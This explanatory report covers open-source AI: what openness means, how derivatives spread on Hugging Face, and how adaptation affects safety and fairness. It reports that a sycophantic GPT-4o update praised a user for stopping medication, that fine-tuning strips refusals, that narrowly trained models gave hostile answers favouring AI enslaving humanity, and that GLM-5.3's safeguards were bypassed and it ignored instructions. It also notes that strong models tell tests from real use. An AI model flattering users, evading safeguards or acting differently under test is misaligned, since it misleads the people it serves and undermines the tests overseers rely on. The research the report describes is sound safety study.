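# Safety, fairness and accountability in open-source AI: candidate mechanisms and why they fall short

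## What is open-source AI, and who changes it after release?

Open-source AI, in the strict sense, is artificial intelligence that anyone may use, study, modify and share, and that comes with the materials needed to do so. People also use the phrase loosely for almost any model they can download, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them.

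When a company publishes an AI model, strangers can adapt copies, pass them on and build products from them. The company can no longer monitor how the model is used or correct it quickly, as it could if it only sold access. This makes safety, fairness and accountability harder to secure. Safety here means that a system does not cause serious harm, whether through misuse or failure. Fairness means that its errors do not fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Accountability means that someone identifiable has to explain what the system did and put right any harm.

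### Weights, and the ways people change them

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and uses its weights to compute a probability for each word that could come next. To train it, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word of a passage, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Later training on example conversations and human ratings turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Nobody can read the resulting file like code, because individual weights don't correspond to rules or facts, but anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further.

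Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. An adapter has a similar effect but leaves the original weights unchanged. It is a small add-on file that the developer trains and the model loads alongside those weights. Quantization, a form of compression, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, usually with some loss of accuracy. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Model Merging* (2026) describes users who do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers behaviour without copying any weights.

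Some of these are downloaded much more than others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Among the most-downloaded models, quantized ones accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Merged models accounted for 1.3%, even though they make up roughly 30% of the entries on a Hugging Face leaderboard for language models, according to *Model Merging*.

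### Open weights and open source

The meaning of "open" was fairly settled for ordinary software. Programmers can read source code, and anyone who has it under a suitable licence can inspect, repair and republish the program. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a single scale from open to closed worked for software because control lay in the source code. They think it fails for AI because a developer can release or withhold the data, weights, code and documentation separately.

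The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It starts from four freedoms, which are to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot lawfully or practically share, but they must still describe it in full. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and most open-weight models do not meet the definition's other requirements.

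White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, split the matter differently. They ask how many of a model's parts the developer released, which they call completeness, and then whether the licence on each part leaves users free, which they call openness. Their scheme has 16 components and three classes:

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, test results, and descriptions of the model and its data |
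| II, Open Tooling | All of that, plus the code for training, running and testing, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | All of that, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and snapshots of the weights during training |

Class I requires the data themselves, which the Open Source Initiative does not. Developers classify their own models, and a use restriction in the licence of any Class III component disqualifies a release altogether. The framework expressly excludes safety, bias, fairness and provenance (the record of what a model was made from), so a Class I release can be unsafe or unfair, although outsiders are better able to find out.

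Few products described as open come near that standard. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers called them open. They scored each on 14 dimensions covering what the maker had released, how well it had documented the system and the terms of access. Each dimension earned one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low.

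As an example, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare BloomZ, from the research collaboration BigScience, with Meta's Llama 2. BigScience published its training code, a detailed account of its data and several peer-reviewed papers. Meta published scripts for running Llama 2 but no training code, and disclosed almost nothing about the data except that they came from public sources. Both makers had called their models "open source". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term open-washing for claiming that label while disclosing so little, and they expected more of it because European law was about to give the label legal value.

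They weight every dimension equally in their score, but acknowledge that this is a choice and that different weights would give a different answer. White and colleagues would not call BLOOM, the model underneath BloomZ, open, because its licence forbids certain uses. A company lawyer checking whether the firm may use BLOOM has reason to agree with them, though for an auditor it is one of the most open models there is.

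The models in the 2024 survey are now outdated. Its successor is the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched with 15 features instead of 14. By 27 August 2026, it ranked more than 100 text systems. The top systems were YuLan-Mini from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ again, and OLMo from the American institute Ai2. Qwen ranked sixth from the bottom.

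People also build on Qwen more than on any other model family. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from August 2026, puts the number of derivatives at 151,448, with some 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. The least documented models are therefore in wide use. Downloads have also shifted away from models with disclosed and available training data. Longpre and colleagues found that these models drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025, the first year in which open-weight models overtook those that met the stricter definition.

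### Down the chain

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, a moderately well-known language model from IBM. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's release: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, but their descendants made the tree five generations deep.

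Suppose a recruitment agency downloads a model from the bottom of that tree to sort job applications. IBM, the upstream developer, chose the training data and ran the first tests, and it knows more about the original model than anyone downstream. But IBM cannot recall downloaded copies, and it does not learn how people use them.

The first downstream developer receives the weights and whatever IBM wrote about them. That developer can change any of the model's behaviour, including its refusals, but cannot inspect data that IBM withheld. Each later developer has the same control over the weights but usually knows less about the model, because it depends on what its predecessors recorded. Some of these intermediaries are large. Longpre and colleagues describe a new group of them, including lmstudio-community and mlx-community, that mostly convert other people's models into formats that run efficiently.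 Three of them together accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

Hugging Face, the hosting platform, can see the files, the download counts, and the parent model and licence that the uploader declared. It can remove a page or make users accept conditions before they download, but it cannot control copies on people's own disks.

The agency is the deployer. Only the agency sees the real applications next to the model's rankings. It writes the instructions, sets the cut-off, decides whether a person checks the result, and can switch to another model. It may never have heard of the developers between itself and IBM. The applicant sees a rejection, cannot change the system, and may not know that a model read the application.

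A model can also draw on more than one model family, which a simple tree doesn't show. For example, three companies shaped the behaviour of Skywork-OR1, which is listed in the index by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, before anyone deployed it. Skywork started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on outputs of its own model R1.

### How many models, and how good

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, with more than 200,000 companies among its customers and visitors. Nvidia has published over 500 models there, so it will be both an upstream developer and the owner of the main hosting platform.

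A small share of the three million models accounts for most downloads. When Longpre and colleagues excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, they removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, and warns that when the developers of those models share neither data nor code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. Most downloads are also of small models. The mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion weights, but the median was 406 million, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

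Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, as individuals and volunteer groups took over much of the adapting. Among makers of the main open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese developers overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The size of that lead depends heavily on the counting method. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41% of downloads over the past year to Chinese models. Longpre and colleagues, who assign a third of downloads to users with no affiliation, put China's share at 17.1% and the United States' at 15.8% for the year to August 2025.

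The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had surpassed it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

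Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be more accurate. None of these comparisons includes models that laboratories have built but not released. If the pattern holds, an ability that appears in a released closed model, whether useful or dangerous, will be available in a downloadable model within about a year.

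### What openness is good for

Outsiders can examine an open system without its maker's consent. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on a public dataset, and researchers who audited that dataset found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes in it. They would have learned much less from the model's weights alone. Researchers can also keep using a downloaded model after its maker withdraws it, which lets others repeat their experiments. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that many studies relied on OpenAI's davinci models, and that other scientists could not repeat this work after OpenAI retired the models.

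A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending records to anyone. Small language communities can adapt a model that its maker would never have adapted for them. For example, Bram Vanroy, a single developer, built the Dutch model Fietje on Microsoft's Phi-2. This benefit is uneven, since Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives generally drift from supporting many languages towards English only. The European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* adds that openness lets universities, public bodies and firms use AI without depending on a proprietary supplier.

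The evidence for the claim about power is mixed. Downloads on Hugging Face have spread well beyond Google, Meta and OpenAI, which once drew 40% to 60% of them and now draw a marginal share. But concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew, and Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models still account for 80% of all use and 95% of revenue.

White and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, list five properties that distinguish open models: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt them locally, the developer's inability to withdraw them, and its inability to monitor their use. Each property brings both benefits and risks. For example, the developer's inability to monitor use keeps a hospital's records private, but it also hides a fraudster's activity from the developer.

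## What happens to safety when anyone can modify a model?

A company that sells access to a chatbot usually protects it in layers. One program screens each request before the model receives it, and another screens the answer before the user sees it. The model itself declines some requests because its developer trained it to. The company also keeps records of what customers do, closes the accounts of those who misuse the service, and can quickly replace the model. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are included when people download a model's published weights.

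### What the developer gives up

The filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave them out. Meta publishes a filter called Llama Guard for its Llama models, but whoever downloads a model decides whether to install the filter.

A model's refusals are stored in its weights, which anyone who downloads the model can change. Deliberately removing the refusals costs very little compared with training the model. Researchers call the effort required the model's tamper resistance. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand manipulative prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass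 its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts.

The developer also can't see how people use the model once they download it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places where people run such models: their own computers, general-purpose machines rented from a cloud company such as Google, and paid services such as Together or Amazon Bedrock that run the model for them. By default, the developer can't monitor use in any of them. The paid services know which model they are running, so the developer could ask them to watch for abuse, but someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use their own machine.

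Monitoring is far from perfect even where it is possible. When a customer asks a closed model to find flaws in a program, the developer can't easily tell whether the customer wants to fix the program or break into it.

Finally, a developer cannot take back an open release, but it can replace a model that it hosts. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and in one widely shared conversation it praised a user for giving up medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and finished in about a day, without users having to do anything.

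In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. OpenAI warned in the model card, the document that describes a model's purpose and risks, that determined attackers could retrain the models, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. If gpt-oss had turned out to have the same fault as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. But anyone who preferred the old version or hadn't heard of the problem could have kept using it, and every derivative made from the faulty version would have needed its own repair.

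Restricting who may download a model's weights does not reliably prevent other people from modifying it. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but someone leaked the weights, and people passed copies directly to one another.

### Losing safety by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model do not want to make it dangerous. They might want it to tutor schoolchildren or answer questions about insurance. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals.

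The researchers used two models that were current at the time: Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own servers. They trained each model for a single pass through common datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions and answers about images.

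Before and after this training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of forbidden uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
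| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting values differ slightly because each dataset had its own standing instructions to the model. Refusals weakened in all five cases, but most harmful requests still did not get the worst kind of answer.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A network that learns something new can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Being helpful can also conflict with being harmless, so training that rewards only helpfulness may push a model towards compliance. Both explanations fit how fine-tuning works, because if the dataset contains no refusals, training does not penalize the model for losing the tendency to refuse.

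Safety also declined unevenly. After fine-tuning, models were consistently more likely to answer requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than requests in other categories. A developer who tried a few violent requests after fine-tuning and saw the model refuse them could therefore miss the damage. Training in larger, rougher steps generally weakened safety further.

Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

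These models are long obsolete, and the percentages may not hold for models released in 2026. The grades cover what the models wrote, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much harm the answers could do in practice. But the results show that a developer cannot assume a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

Fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety more than Llama's, so the problem isn't confined to open weights. But OpenAI runs the fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can inspect customers' data, mix in safety examples, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. With a downloaded model, whoever does the fine-tuning is responsible for that work and may not know it's needed.

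Training on a narrow task can also damage a model's behavior far beyond its refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of the answers were hostile or harmful, including some in favor of AI enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

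Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it was supposed to help. Betley and colleagues also found a weaker effect in open-weight models, including one from the Qwen family. They chose the eight questions partly because those brought out the behaviour, and the rate was lower on a broader set.

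Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) soon reproduced the effect with different data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They used bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, small enough for a phone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced the effect to patterns inside the model that are also active when it processes the speech of unsavoury characters. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

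The repair takes little effort, but somebody has to notice the problem first. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own old code would probably test whether the result writes good code, but it has little reason to check how the model answers questions about humanity. However, few companies have data as uniformly bad as the sets in these experiments, and nobody has shown how often the effect occurs in ordinary products.

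### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The argument about deliberate misuse became much more concrete in the second half of 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software. Z.ai published the weights after a two-week delay for safety work.

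In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities, but had not released it to the public. The company described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow, such as copying files. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

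On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of the Chinese model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If both models made the same number of attempts, the difference could be chance.

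In simulated tests, Anthropic also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models running with their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells access to closed models, and a free model of similar ability competes with them. It also designed the tests and chose which of its own models to compare. But CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, supports Anthropic's claim about GLM-5.3's ability. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

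Irregular, a security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models. In separate tests, it also repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

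Even safeguards with a failure rate of zero would not have made the published weights safe, for the reason CAISI gave about GLM-5.2. But weak safeguards reduce the skill an attacker needs, and they let people misuse the model through an ordinary website without modifying anything.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied to the warnings on 6 October in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert agreed that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, but pointed out that its weights had been public for more than a month with little evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Security incidents were already increasing and would have increased faster. Those who feared open weights had in effect made a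 testable prediction, and it looked likely to be wrong.

This view became harder to defend in the following weeks. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in the programming platform GitLab, became known as "Black October", and reports of hacks increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier post but admitted to being nervous about it and to not being a security expert. Lambert now thought the word "fine" understated an expensive period of repair for the whole software industry.

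Lambert's second post also describes an experiment by Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert thinks this shows both the danger and its limits, because the flaw was real but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page and then make use of what it collected.

Part of the disagreement is about what people had predicted. Lambert was answering statements like one from the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Two months without a collapse of public infrastructure is good evidence against that prediction, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim of a significant increase in what attackers can do, because the public might not notice such an increase.

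The question is harder to settle without monitoring. Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But a criminal who runs the model at home leaves no records with Z.ai, and the victim sees only the attack. Black October is just as hard to interpret, because defenders with closed models were searching for flaws at the same time, and somebody is often already repairing a flaw when it is disclosed.

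### Measuring what a release adds

Criminals hacked computers long before anyone published GLM-5.3, so the existence of harm says little about the effect of an open release. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. They divide the assessment into six steps:

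1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm would exist without open models.
3. Establish what defences would exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

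Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. For instance, researchers might have established that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses without checking whether the same information was on Wikipedia.

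Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to fake sexual images of real people and judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people without special skill produce them, and users could fine-tune a model on a specific person. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. There were already documented victims, and good defences were hard to find.

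For automated searching for software flaws, they judged it to be low. That was in early 2024, and GLM-5.3 changes several of the inputs:

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | The same people can also automate the writing of exploits |
| Existing risk | Free tools already help attackers, who need only one flaw | Strong closed models exist, mostly behind safeguards |
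| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Also the repairs that began with Mythos Preview |
| Evidence of added harm | No known case of criminals using open models this way | High scores in tests, but no serious attack publicly attributed by 6 October |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Still true, but Lambert cites a report that emergency response teams are strained |
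| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance with attackers does not shift dramatically | Defenders had Mythos-level ability to themselves for less than five months |

The answer depends mainly on the comparison in the second step. For misuse, the relevant comparison is with the abilities that criminals could already obtain, and GLM-5.3 adds a good deal to those. Mythos Preview could do as much in April, but Anthropic restricted it, and the safeguarded Claude models withstood the attacks that GLM-5.3 did not. The marginal risk is therefore no longer clearly low, though nobody has yet measured it in actual harm.

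Closed models may not be a safe baseline, so Kapoor and colleagues insist that an assessor examine how well those models' safeguards work. If attackers could easily misuse the best closed models, an equally capable open release would add less risk.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their six steps for assessing such a risk as a rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits of releasing it and the drawbacks of withholding it, and they cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

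### Small steps that add up

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new open model lets criminals do 10% more damage than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after eight releases the damage has more than doubled (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), and no single decision caused the whole increase.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the modified model remained less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. Compared with open-weight models that were already available, it might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Comparing a model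 with those already available is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer.

The baseline has risen quickly since then. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary hacking tests, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. GLM-5.3 also went well beyond GLM-5.2. Comparing open models with closed ones has the same problem. Closed models improve too, so an open model that always trails them by a few months will always seem to add little ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another open model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

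Kapoor and colleagues' method, read strictly, avoids part of this difficulty. Its second and third steps describe a world without any open models, so earlier open releases don't belong in the baseline. But nobody can observe such a world in 2026, whereas any developer can look up a rival's test scores.

Harm may also accumulate less steadily than in the example. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws, and attackers can't exploit a flaw once it has been repaired everywhere. If repairs keep pace with discoveries, many small increases in ability could produce little lasting harm. But repairs won't keep pace everywhere, because many organisations install updates late or never.

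A single assessment at release is not enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further. Pre-release tests have also become less reliable, because the strongest models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. The framework recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new evaluation. If a closed model did badly in that evaluation, its developer could withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. The developer of an open-weight model could warn people and help defenders prepare, but the copies would remain in use.

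## What happens to fairness when a model is adapted?

Fine-tuning can change which groups a model favours, as well as which requests it refuses. If a recruiter adapts an open-weight model to screen job applications, the adapted model may reject far more people from one group than the original did. The recruiter may not notice, because the model still ranks applicants and writes sensible text. Checking for the problem requires a measure of fairness, and the usual measures conflict.

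### Two measures that conflict

Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and passes some of them on to an interviewer. One measure compares selection rates. Under this measure, which researchers call statistical parity, the model is fair if applicants from both groups have the same probability of passing:

P(pass | A) = P(pass | B)

A second measure compares error rates. The model can reject a qualified applicant or pass an unqualified one, and it is fair in this sense if each mistake is equally common in both groups:

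P(reject | qualified, A) = P(reject | qualified, B)

P(pass | unqualified, A) = P(pass | unqualified, B)

Both sound reasonable, but they usually conflict when the groups have different shares of qualified applicants (different base rates). In the invented example below, the model passes 70% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
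| Qualified | 60 | 50 |
| Qualified and passed | 42 | 35 |
| Unqualified and passed | 8 | 10 |
| Total passed | 50 | 45 |

The error rates are identical, yet the selection rates are 50% and 45%. The company could pass five more people from group B, but then the error rates would differ.

If a model has the same error rates for two groups with different base rates, it selects them at different rates unless it passes unqualified applicants as readily as qualified ones. Let q be a group's base rate (the share of its applicants who are qualified), t the share of qualified applicants who pass, and f the share of unqualified applicants who pass. The group's selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for groups A and B, their selection rates differ by (q_A − q_B)(t − f), which is zero only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent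 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out the same conflict for average scores.

An interviewer might care about something else, namely how far to trust a pass. In the example, 84% of those who pass from group A are qualified, but only 78% of those from group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how this share, here called v, depends on the other quantities:

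f = q/(1 − q) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v and t are the same for both groups but q is not, f has to differ.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also have had equal error rates for both groups.

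Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version for risk scores, which applies to human judges as well as algorithms. Suppose that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a group then equals its base rate q, the share of its members who are qualified. If unqualified people score x on average and qualified people score y, then (1 − q)x + qy = q. Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the scores are never wrong. Even approximate fairness requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

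*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict between fairness criteria by separating the score from the decision based on it. It shows that the score can mean the same thing for every group while the decisions have equal error rates. The method removed the imbalance in COMPAS's risk classifications, but it cannot reconcile equal selection rates with equal error rates, because both describe the decision.

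Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to use. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime, and stresses that fairness is an ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice also depends on how far one trusts the judgments of who is "qualified". If managers have underrated people from group B for years, their ratings will understate the share of the group that is qualified, and a model with equal error rates measured against those ratings will repeat the managers' mistake.

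### The recruiter's model

Suppose the table describes a base model whose model card reports the ratio between the two selection rates, 45/50 or 0.90. US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline for hiring in 1978. Under this rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, and the base model is well above that threshold.

A recruiter now fine-tunes the model on records of past hires. These records show whom the company hired, not necessarily who could do the job. If managers used to favour group A, the training rewards the model for favouring it too. The new version still passes 50 of the 100 applicants from group A but only 35 of the 100 from group B, so the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's has fallen to 0.70.

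Error rates may have changed too. If 27 of those 35 people are qualified, the model now rejects 23 of the 50 qualified applicants in group B, or 46%, compared with 30% in group A. In that case, the recruiter's model is worse on both measures, but the model card that came with the download still lists 0.90, which was correct for the original weights.

A small firm might struggle to detect the change even if it looked for it. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. A gap of fifteen points would arise by chance about one time in thirty, but with only 20 applicants per group it would be weak evidence of a real difference.

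### Why nobody can certify the base model

More thorough testing by the upstream developer would not have prevented this. Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose language model is fair, because fairness depends on facts that are settled only when someone uses the model.

One of these is the population. Suppose someone uses the base model from the table, with its weights and error rates unchanged, in a city where only 20 of the 100 applicants in group B are qualified. The model passes 14 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, for a total of 30, and the ratio drops from 0.90 to 0.60. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population to which someone might apply it.

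Whether a model should use sensitive information also depends on the task. A lender should probably ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Somebody drafting an email about a dispute at work may want the model to take into account the part gender played in it. A developer who removed everything that could be sensitive in some setting would be left with a model of little use.

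Information about people's personal characteristics is hardly possible to remove from a language model's data. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of borrowers, but language models learn from ordinary text, which is full of clues to people's backgrounds. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models readily inferred personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. A model may therefore still be able to infer applicants' characteristics after a recruiter deletes names and pronouns from their applications.

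Finally, models that are fair on their own can be unfair when combined. For example, two screening models might each pass 50 of the 100 applicants in each group when tested alone. If the second model passes the same 50 people as the first in group A but the other 50 in group B, an employer who interviews only applicants who pass both will see 50 people from group A and nobody from group B. This matters for open-weight models because downstream developers often combine them with other systems.

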